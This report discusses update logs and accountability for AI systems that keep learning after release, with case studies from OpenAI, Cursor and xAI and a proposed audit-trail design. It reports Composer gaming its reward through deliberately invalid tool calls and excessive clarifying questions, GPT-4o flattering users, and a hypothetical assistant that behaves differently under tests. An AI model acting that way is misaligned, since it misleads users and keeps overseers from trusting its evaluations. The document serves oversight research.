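# Recording what a deployed AI model learns, and who answers for it

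## What does a deployed model learn, and why keep a record of it?

An update log for an AI system is a dated list of the lasting changes to the system after its release, with the source of each change and the person or rule that approved it. Software teams have kept similar lists of code changes for decades. Keeping one is harder for AI systems because some now change through ordinary use, without anyone at the company writing or even looking at the change. Researchers in AI governance and in industry have proposed update logs for such systems so that, when one starts to behave harmfully, someone can find out where the behaviour came from and who is accountable for it.

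### The frozen model

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by running its input through billions of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers. A program gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over a vast quantity of text. Later rounds of training reward whole answers, using human ratings or automatic checks, and the model acquires habits such as refusing to help with a weapon mostly in these rounds. A developer can save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, at any moment. Launching a product amounts to choosing one checkpoint and letting the public use it.

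The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), by the researcher Fazl Barez, describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once a model is frozen, conversations with users do not change its weights. The developer may collect those conversations and train a successor on them, but the successor is tested separately before it replaces the old model. A government safety institute that tests the frozen model is therefore testing the same model that users will get, and its report holds until the next version.

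Much of the paperwork for a deployed model depends on this frozen-model assumption. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on letting a released model go on learning, lists what a checkpoint accumulates between release and retirement: a benchmark report, a red-team review (in which testers attack the model on purpose), integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. Each applies to one exact set of weights. Changing the weights voids the certification, and the paper identifies that loss, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of learning after release.

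### How a system changes after release

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts learning after release into three levels by where the system keeps what it has learned.

At the lowest level, a deployed model keeps what it learns only for the length of a session, as chatbots everywhere do. If a user asks a chatbot to give recipes in grams, it does so for the rest of the conversation because the request is still in the context window, the text the model processes before each reply. In a new conversation, the recipes are back in cups. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that the improvement from a correction likewise disappears when the feedback leaves the context.

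At the next level, the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions. A chatbot that still takes account of a user's nut allergy a month later has saved a line of text about it, called a memory entry, while its weights remain unchanged. Coding agents that keep files of notes and systems that look up documents before answering also belong at this level. Systems of this kind are also in wide use.

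The third level changes the model's weights. A coding assistant might adjust its weights whenever programmers accept or reject its suggestions, until it writes in the team's house style without being told to. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this level as a matter of research. It is still rare in products, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model that Cursor retrains on user interactions as often as every five hours. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason current language models are largely static. There is no agreed remedy. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods and found none that handled every kind of change. Some picked up new tasks quickly but lost earlier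 abilities, while others accumulated knowledge steadily but resisted new updates.

People also change a deployed system on purpose. The provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) releases a new version every so often. The provider or a deployer (an organisation that uses the system in its own work) may also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. If a shop's customer-service bot stops discussing refunds on a Tuesday, someone may have edited its instructions on Monday night. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave new versions out of their scheme because their subject is automatic adaptation. A log has to include them because they are routine and people outside the company often have no way of seeing them.

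*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking. The researchers held 20-turn conversations in which another model played a troubled user, and graded every reply for behaviours such as flattery, escalation and pushback. When they tested the same model name again two months later, through OpenAI's interface for programmers, the behaviour had completely reversed.

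In this report, an update is a lasting change to the model's weights, its stored memory, or the prompts and filters around it. Learning within a session does not count because it leaves nothing behind, but it can become an update if the system saves it. For example, when a user mentions a nut allergy, this affects only the rest of that conversation unless the system stores the information.

### Why a safety evaluation goes out of date

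The Oxford post uses an invented coding assistant called CodeBot as an example. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default, so it passes. After release, its weights change each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

Over six months, CodeBot may become better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Other users object when it refuses a request, saying that they test systems for a living, and most of them are telling the truth. If the learning process rewards whatever satisfies users, CodeBot will learn that people who object are usually honest, and it will refuse less often. It may also become more cautious when a query looks like a formal test. All of this can happen without an attacker. After such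 changes, the evaluators' report no longer describes the deployed system, even though it was accurate when they wrote it.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, but there is experimental evidence that retraining a model for one purpose can change its behaviour in other areas. Kaplan (2026) cites some of it in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. In another, fine-tuning (a further, smaller round of training) on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

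Kaplan's own experiment fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all of it. Training on harmful advice pushed the models towards self-interested choices and compliance with harmful requests far more than training on correct advice did. One of the two models reasons step by step before it answers. When three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers were still indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, and the change appeared only at 90 percent. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same weights gave answers that worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. A model that had already changed would therefore have passed a repeat of the original safety test run with the usual settings. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, though, so the size of the effect in a product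 that learns from ordinary users is still a guess.

Fixing the weights does not keep a pre-release evaluation valid if the system has a memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a tester would have to reproduce months of accumulated entries, including how earlier entries led to later ones, and that this is probably impractical before release. Memories also differ between users, so two customers who started with the same product in March may be using rather different systems by June.

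The natural reply is to test again after each update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, offers a simple measure of how far behaviour has moved between one version and the next. On a fixed set of *n* test requests it comes to

$$D = \frac{k}{n}$$

where *k* is the number of requests that get a different type of outcome from the new version than from the old one. The types are broad: an answer, a refusal to answer, a referral to a human, permission for an action. If a team keeps 2,000 test requests and 30 of them flip from refusal to answer after an update, *D* is 0.015, and somebody should read those 30. The change may be an improvement. The measure also misses a good deal, since a system that used to answer a question correctly and now answers it wrongly scores zero, which is why *RADE* pairs it with separate checks of correctness.

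A full test of each new version is practical when versions come out every few months. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to run one after every step for a system that adapts constantly, and differently for each user. The Oxford post adds that a system that learns from all its interactions will also learn from the test, and may get better at passing tests without getting safer.

### What an update log adds

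If testing cannot keep up, investigators need a way to trace the cause after something goes wrong. The Oxford post suggests four possible responses. One is update logging, in which regulators would require detailed logs of what a model learned in deployment. The other three are limiting how far a system may drift from its tested state before it is evaluated again, separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn, and certifying systems continuously while regulators monitor them in real time. According to the post, none of the four is fully developed.

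Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, propose much the same thing from an engineering perspective. Most of them work at Huawei, and they write about companies that adapt a general model to law, medicine or finance and must adapt it again whenever the general model changes. They call for logs of "what changed, when and why it changed, who approved the change", along with the change's later effects. They focus on versions that people train and release, whereas the Oxford post is about a model that learns while it serves users, so a log of every update has to cover both.

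Many companies already keep logs of another kind. An operation log records what a system did: the requests it received, the answers it gave, the tools it used. An update log records what changed the system. The notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues makes the difference exact. They treat each output as a random draw from a distribution

$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

where *x* is the request and *z* is the internal state of the system after turn *t* of session *s*, including its weights and its memories. In a frozen system *z* always keeps its starting value. An operation log holds *x* and the output. With a frozen system that is nearly enough, because an investigator can put the same request to the same version and watch what comes out. (Nearly, because outputs vary by chance. Kaplan reports a study in which unchanged versions of two OpenAI models disagreed with themselves 2.8 and 7.0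 percent of the time.) Once *z* moves, the same request can bring a different answer for a reason that appears nowhere in the request or the answer. Kirgis and colleagues had transcripts of their conversations, which is as good an operation log as anyone could want. The transcripts could not tell them whether OpenAI had replaced the model or edited a prompt.

An update log is a record of provenance. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which others can use to judge its quality and reliability. For an AI system, the thing may be a memory entry or a version of the model. The accompanying data model, *Prov-dm*, includes the agents responsible for what was produced, so it can easily record an approver's name.

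Accountability requires more than having a name on file. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines the word more narrowly than most people do. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament; the forum can ask questions and pass judgement; and the actor may face consequences. Bovens says transparency alone is not enough, because publishing information does not necessarily lead any particular body to scrutinise it. By that standard, a company could keep a perfect update log and still be accountable to nobody if no outsider had the power to demand the log and act on it.

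The proposal examined here is to record at least the source, time and approver of every update to a deployed system. Its supporters hope these records will make it possible to trace a harmful behaviour to the update that introduced it, and to correct the behaviour by deleting the memory entry or by rollback (returning the system to an earlier version). They also hope the records will make it possible to assign responsibility to someone whom a forum can question.

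A team can roll a system back without learning what went wrong, or identify the cause and be unable to remove it cleanly. Deleting a harmful document from a store is easy, but the Oxford post notes that nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights reliably. Restoring an earlier checkpoint loses everything useful that the system has learned since. Recording an approver's name establishes who approved an update, but not whether that update caused the harm. If an automatic rule approved the update, somebody still has to answer for the rule.

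## What have developers found when they traced a bad behaviour to its source?

OpenAI, Cursor and xAI have each described how a product began to behave in a way the company did not want, and what its staff found when they looked for the cause. The OpenAI and Cursor cases involve habits that training put into a model's weights. In the xAI case, somebody edited a prompt without permission. The model learned nothing from the edit, but the case directly tests how useful a record of approvals is.

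### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Most bugs in a model show up as a failed evaluation or a jump in a training metric, and staff can match them to a particular change. But this habit developed gradually over several releases, and a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless.

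OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI did not pursue them for some months.

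GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise. This time the analysis connected the creatures with a setting that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. One option, "Nerdy", ran on a system prompt that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Response for response, then, goblins were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere:

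$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78$$

If the models had merely picked up a fashion from the internet, OpenAI reasons, the goblins would have been spread more evenly.

The Nerdy prompt explained some of this, but the rate was also climbing from one release to the next, which suggested that training was also a cause. Reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards whole answers, scores them with one or more reward signals. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal that staff had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

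Goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The team plotted mentions over the course of training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the tic had transferred from one setting to the other, and describes a loop that would make it worse. Some highly rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Staff then reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

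The evidence for transfer is good but not conclusive, because anything else in training that favoured creatures in both settings would also have produced two parallel curves. An otherwise identical training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run. Its fix doesn't isolate the reward's effect either, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data together.

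OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the team found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added a line to the standing instructions there. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the line, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a short command that starts Codex without the ban, so a user can remove the ban on one machine while the company's own log would still list it as in force.

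OpenAI does not identify the person or team that approved the Nerdy reward, or give the date when training first used it.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

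OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff test many small training adjustments separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model and evaluate it. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also like to hear that they are right. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

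The standard evaluations looked good before the release, as did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results instead, and now calls that the wrong decision.

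*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives a fuller account. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update. According to four employees, the version that staff came to call HH stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway. The article says that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but it does not identify who made the final decision, which OpenAI's own account attributes only to "we".

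Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. So within five days ChatGPT's users had at least three combinations of weights and system prompt, all called GPT-4o. A log that listed only new models would have omitted Sunday's prompt edit.

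OpenAI could easily identify the bad version, HH, because it knew what it had released on Friday, but finding out what was wrong with it was harder. On Monday several teams reviewed what had gone into HH and, according to the newspaper, identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI was more cautious later that week, on Friday. Its "early assessment" was that each of the changes "may have played a part" in combination. It added that memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

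OpenAI's rollback restored a version that was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company returned to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote after the episode that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. To fix a problem by rolling back, a developer has to know which earlier version is free of it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had no good way to tell.

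Afterwards OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. It also promised to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch", in effect adding an approval step that had been missing. Its release notes had contained too little about the April changes, so it said it would announce even subtle updates in future, with their known limitations.

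### Composer's two loopholes

Cursor makes an AI code editor, and its account of its Composer model dates from March 2026. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired the company, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported in November that the product was now called Grok Build.

Composer was not the first model that Cursor trained on live use. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe Tab, a simpler model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step of training. The post explains the reward with a simplified example. A suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75, one that the user rejects earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected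 reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is above zero only when *p* is more than a quarter, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion when the chance of it being accepted is lower than that. The training worked as intended. The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Making no suggestion is a sensible option for Tab, but in Composer, which carries out whole tasks, similar ways of avoiding a bad score became loopholes.

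Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's training cycle, which starts with software in the editor that records users' reactions as data. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from conversations with the current checkpoint and turns them into reward signals. It then adjusts all the model's weights and checks the adjusted model for serious regressions, using tests that include its own CursorBench. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and the cycle starts again. Cursor keeps the cycle to about five hours because the method works best on data from the same model that is being trained, and older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

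In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the method made edits 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's code. It reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent and waiting time by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, and the same process also produced two unwanted habits.

One bad behaviour involved tool calls, the commands through which Cursor's Composer model reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally threw away training examples with invalid calls, so an invalid call could never earn a bad score. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the bad score that a real attempt would probably earn. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

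The other habit was harder to see. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants some of these questions, since programmers' requests are often ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never gave way to an incentive to edit, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, and the share then stabilised.

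Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas a real user who wants working code will object. This argument is persuasive for broken tool calls but less so for the clarifying questions, because a single question seems polite and the pattern only appears when someone plots thousands of conversations together.

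Developers can also catch cheating in a simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a codebase. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor found and diagnosed both cases with monitoring tools that use AI agents.

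Cursor does not say when the two habits occurred in live use or how long either took to trace. It also does not make clear whether a person looks at the test results before each deployment or whether deployment depends on a fixed threshold.

### Grok's edited prompt

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence, in answers on unrelated subjects. Someone who asked why business software is hard to replace might get a paragraph on attacks on farmers. The remarks were easy to notice, and the replies were public.

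According to xAI's explanation, reprinted by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said the change had bypassed its existing review process, but did not explain how, name the person responsible or publish the wording of the change. A widely shared Grok reply to a user attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output about its own prompt is not evidence of who edited it.

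xAI's statement was out by 16 May, as The Decoder (2025) noted, so the search took two days at most. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could examine every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

This was the second such incident in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when the chatbot briefly censored some sources in February.

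An incident in July tested the public record of prompts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI's investigation later found that an update to code upstream of the chatbot, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, had changed Grok's behaviour. Meanwhile, Grok posted antisemitic and Nazi-themed replies. The faulty update was active for 16 hours, according to the broadcaster KEYT. xAI traced the problem to instructions in outdated code, one of which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

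In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this sentence was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Anyone who had checked that history to explain Grok's behaviour that week would not have found the sentence. The company had been copying prompts to the public page by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt there automatically on deployment.

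### Where a complete log would have helped

The four cases compare as follows.

| Case | How people noticed | Time to find the cause | Records that helped | Approver | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins (OpenAI) | User complaints about tone; a researcher's request to count the word | About four months from first count to withdrawal of Nerdy | Word counts by personality; scored answers from training; fine-tuning data | Not identified | Personality and reward removed; data filtered; instruction added to Codex |
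| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | User complaints after release | A weekend to identify the version as faulty; cause within it still tentative a week after release | Release history; list of combined changes; testers' comments | "We"; press names the executive overseeing the update | Rollback; tests for sycophancy; explicit approval of behaviour |
| Composer (Cursor) | Monitoring of edit rate; not stated for tool calls | Not stated | Edit rate over time | Not identified | Broken calls count as failures; reward function changed |
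| Grok, May 2025 (xAI) | Off-topic public replies | Two days at most | Time of the prompt change | None, by xAI's account; editor not named | Prompts published; stricter review; constant monitoring |

A complete update log would have helped most in the Grok case. The cause was a single edit to the prompt, which anyone able to compare the 13 May and 14 May versions would have found in minutes. xAI probably did something similar, since it could state the exact time of the change. A log could also have helped before anyone complained. According to xAI, nobody had approved the change, so the log entry would have lacked an approver, and software could have flagged that even at 3:15 in the morning. This assumes that the employee could not bypass the log as well as the review, and that the log covered every text that reached the model, including instructions in old code like those xAI blamed in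 July.

xAI did not publicly name who made the change in May, but it may well have known, since a company can keep a full record and release only part of it. How much the name would help someone seeking compensation is a legal question. xAI offered the public a promise of better review, three months after an earlier unauthorised change.

OpenAI spent the two days between releasing the GPT-4o update and the decision realising that the behaviour was bad, so better records would not have found the faulty version any sooner. A list of the changes would not have identified the cause either, because OpenAI already had that list and had tested the changes one by one. The trouble seems to have come from the combination. To find which changes caused it together, a developer has to train versions with some changes left out, and *k* changes give 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible versions. OpenAI names three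 kinds of change, which would need eight versions, counting the original and the full update, but these are only examples from a longer list. Each version would also need a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI did not yet have among its release checks.

The log might have been more useful on the day of the decision. Model Behavior's warning was in a Slack channel. If the update record had included the warning above a space for the approver's name, the approver would have had to sign beneath it. They might have signed anyway, given how good the numbers looked.

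Such a record would also be useful long after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. An investigator with a dated list of versions and prompts, and a note of which users had each, could establish whether a given conversation was with HH, GG or something else. The list would not show whether that version caused the crisis.

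A log would have shortened the search for the cause of the goblins, but not finished it. OpenAI knew in November that the word "goblin" had become more common with a particular release. The obvious place to start would have been a list of everything new in that release's training, and if the Nerdy reward was on it, staff might have looked there months earlier. But the entry would have read something like "reward for playful, nerdy style", which would not have suggested a link to goblins. OpenAI found the link by comparing thousands of scored answers, which it could do because it still had the answers and the scores, a much larger record than a list of changes. It took a further experiment to find that the habit had spread beyond Nerdy.

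If OpenAI had recorded which earlier models wrote the examples in each set of fine-tuning data, it could have looked up every model at risk, including GPT-5.5, on the day it found the cause. GPT-5.5 was already in training and might already have picked up the habit, but the company would have known about the risk before its employees noticed the habit in Codex.

A log of every update would not have explained Composer's broken tool calls. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release more than 30 in a week, and each entry would give the same kind of source (user interactions) and the same approval (a pass on the tests). The cause was Cursor's rule of discarding invalid calls, which had been in place from the beginning. A log of changes would omit that rule because it stayed the same while the model adapted to it. An investigator would need a description of the reward and the data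 cleaning, and someone who could see how a model might exploit them.

The drop in editing is similarly hard to trace. Staff could compare the edit rate with the checkpoint dates to see when the decline began. But if the decline was gradual, each checkpoint would have contributed a little, and there would be no single faulty update. Developers use methods such as data attribution and searching through saved checkpoints to divide up the responsibility in such cases, with mixed success.

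In all three cases of learned behaviour, people also had to decide what to measure before any record could help them. OpenAI had its models' answers all along, but it learned about the goblins because one researcher asked for a count of the word "goblin".

### What the companies left out

The companies chose what to disclose in these accounts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and did not mention that testers had expressed doubts. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, recalls calling that statement "relatively thin" and compares the longer one that followed to a good engineering postmortem. But the longer statement also had gaps. It described the restored version as giving "more balanced responses", but journalists reported that this version had a sycophancy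 problem too. It listed "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, while employees told the newspaper that daily return visits had helped HH win.

The published cases probably make tracing look easier than it is, because companies have little reason to publish an investigation that found nothing. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those there have been. The goblin story is funny and ends with a cause and a fix. Cursor described its two loopholes in a post promoting its training method, after it had closed both. Grok and GPT-4o misbehaved in front of a very large audience, so xAI and OpenAI had little choice but to explain. A developer would face far less pressure to explain if its coding assistant drifted in the same way inside one customer's office.

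## What would the record of one update contain?

Companies already write down much of what belongs in an update record, but in different places. The training settings may be in an experiment tracker, the release date in a deployment log and the approval in an email. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping all of it in a single chronological log. In one example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and months later compliance staff need to know which version the customer was using, what its prompt was and who had approved it.

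### An audit trail in three layers

The design has a capture layer, a store layer and a use layer. Capture relies on small programs called emitters, which run inside the tools a company already uses. Emitters write an entry when a training run starts, saves a checkpoint or finishes an evaluation, when a new version goes live, and when someone changes the settings around the model. Prompts, document indexes, tool definitions and safety filters have version numbers too, so an overnight edit to a system prompt, like the one at xAI, would produce its own entry.

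The store layer keeps the entries in order. Software can only add to the log, and each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so later tampering shows. The use layer lets auditors pull out everything that happened to one deployment between two dates, compare two approved versions, or export the relevant entries for a regulator.

Every entry has the same core fields: its own identifier, a timestamp, the system, the actor, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. It also has a free-form field for details, codes that link it to its neighbour, and an optional signature. An industry can add its own rules. For example, a profile for high-risk systems might require an approval entry before any entry for a completed deployment.

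None of the core fields is called "source" or "approver". The dataset identifier leads to another entry, which gives the data's origin, version and number of rows. The approver's name is in a separate entry as well, because Ojewale and colleagues treat decisions as events in their own right. They define three kinds:

- An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset, the release of a version or a wider rollout.
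- A risk waiver permits an exception to the normal controls, for a limited time or purpose.
- An attestation is a statement that something is true, for instance that the evaluation is complete or the data properly licensed.

Each of these entries gives the person responsible, the reason, the items it applies to, any conditions, and references to documents such as a risk assessment.

If approvals and releases are separate entries, an auditor can search for releases that had no approval before them. Separate entries can also record an approval that comes weeks before a release, covers several releases, or arrives late. Putting the approver's name in a field on the release entry would be simpler, but the release software would then fill in the field, probably with the same name every time. Waivers should also have their own entries, because if a waiver has an end date, a search can then find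 releases that relied on it after that date.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that the design is workable. It plugs into a widely used training tool from the company Hugging Face and into the software that handles requests to a model. Compliance staff can enter an approval, waiver or attestation at the command line without editing code. The log is a text file with one entry per line, and a checking function reports the first place where the chain of codes breaks.

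The library was a demonstration that covered only part of the design. The paper reports no trial at a working company, and it leaves for later research how developers and auditors would use such a log and whether having one changes anybody's behaviour. The demonstration shows that the technical entries take little extra code, but it cannot test whether a busy manager would write an honest reason for an approval.

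### Source, time and approver

The three required fields sound simple, but each can mean several things.

An update might come from a user, a document, a batch of conversations or a reward rule. For a change to the weights, the record needs both the data and the rule that turned it into a training signal. Composer's broken tool calls, for example, came from the rule. The record also needs to show how the data reached its final form. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, plan to record the source, licence and transformation of every training sample for Tantular Cyber, a tool that checks code for security flaws on the developer's own machine. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, adds consent and permissions, which show whether the company was allowed to use the material.

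*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) lists what existing records tend to contain, at minimum, when someone has deliberately edited or deleted a fact: the fact, its sources, links to the evidence, snapshots and the method of the change. Memory entries that an assistant writes for itself are harder to trace.

The time of an update can mean when the company collected the data, when training ran or when the change went live. An investigator usually needs to know first when the change went live, because it cannot have affected conversations from before then. A rollout or a rollback can take a day, as it did with GPT-4o, so the record should give the start and end of a rollout and identify the users it covered.

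The time in a log can also be wrong by accident. Ghifiardi and Rachman were comparing models with Ollama, a program that runs language models on a user's own computer. When Ollama first loaded two of the models, it automatically moved them to new weight files during the test, so it answered the first requests from the old files and the rest from the new ones. The test software had recorded the files' fingerprints only at the start, so its report gave the old version for the whole run. Ghifiardi and Rachman now check the fingerprints again after each part of a test, and plan to check them with every response. For one model, the switch was an update that nobody had requested or approved, and they learned of it only because they were examining their results closely.

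The approver may be a person who signs each update, which is practical when a new version comes out every few months but not when one comes out every five hours. A company that updates more often can have a person approve a standing rule, such as "release the new version if no safety score falls by more than half a point", and let software apply it. Or it can let an automatic test approve updates, with no record of who decided the test was good enough.

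Software runs a standing rule the same way it runs an automatic test, but a standing rule has a named person who adopted it. If the approver field contains only "passed", a court or regulator has nobody to question, so the entry should identify the rule and its version, the result, and the person who adopted the rule.

### Two invented records

The two records below are for the customer-service assistant of an imaginary furniture shop. The first is for a weight update built from one day's user feedback, and the second is for a changed system prompt. All times are UK time.

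| Field | Invented record 1: new weights | Invented record 2: edited prompt | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0412 | 0413 | In what order did the changes happen? |
| Change | Weights, version 7.3 to 7.4 | System prompt, version 31 to 32. Old line: "Offer a refund within 30 days." New line: "Within 30 days, offer store credit first, then a refund." | What was different afterwards, and what would a rollback restore? |
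| Source | 18,240 rated conversations, batch F-0309. Reward rule 12: thumbs-up +1, thumbs-down −1 | Written by J. Ortiz, customer service, at the request of the finance team (ticket 881) | What did the model learn from, or who wrote the text? |
| Date of source | 9 March 2026, 00:00 to 24:00 | 10 March 2026, 14:05 | Could a particular conversation or event have influenced the change? |
| Training | 10 March, 01:10 to 03:40 | None | Which training code and rules were in use? |
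| Live | 10 March, 06:15, all customers | 10 March, 16:30, UK customers only | Which conversations could the change have affected? |
| Approver | Release rule 4, adopted by A. Mensah, head of model quality, on 12 January 2026 | L. Chen, head of customer service, signed at 16:22 | Who has to explain the decision? |
| Evidence | Correct answers: 81.2% to 81.9%. Harmful requests refused: 98.6% to 98.3%. Rule 4 allows a fall of 0.5 points | No tests. Waiver 31, signed by L. Chen, allows untested prompt edits until 31 March | What could the approver have known? |
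| Reason | Daily update | Reduce the cost of refunds | What was the change for? |

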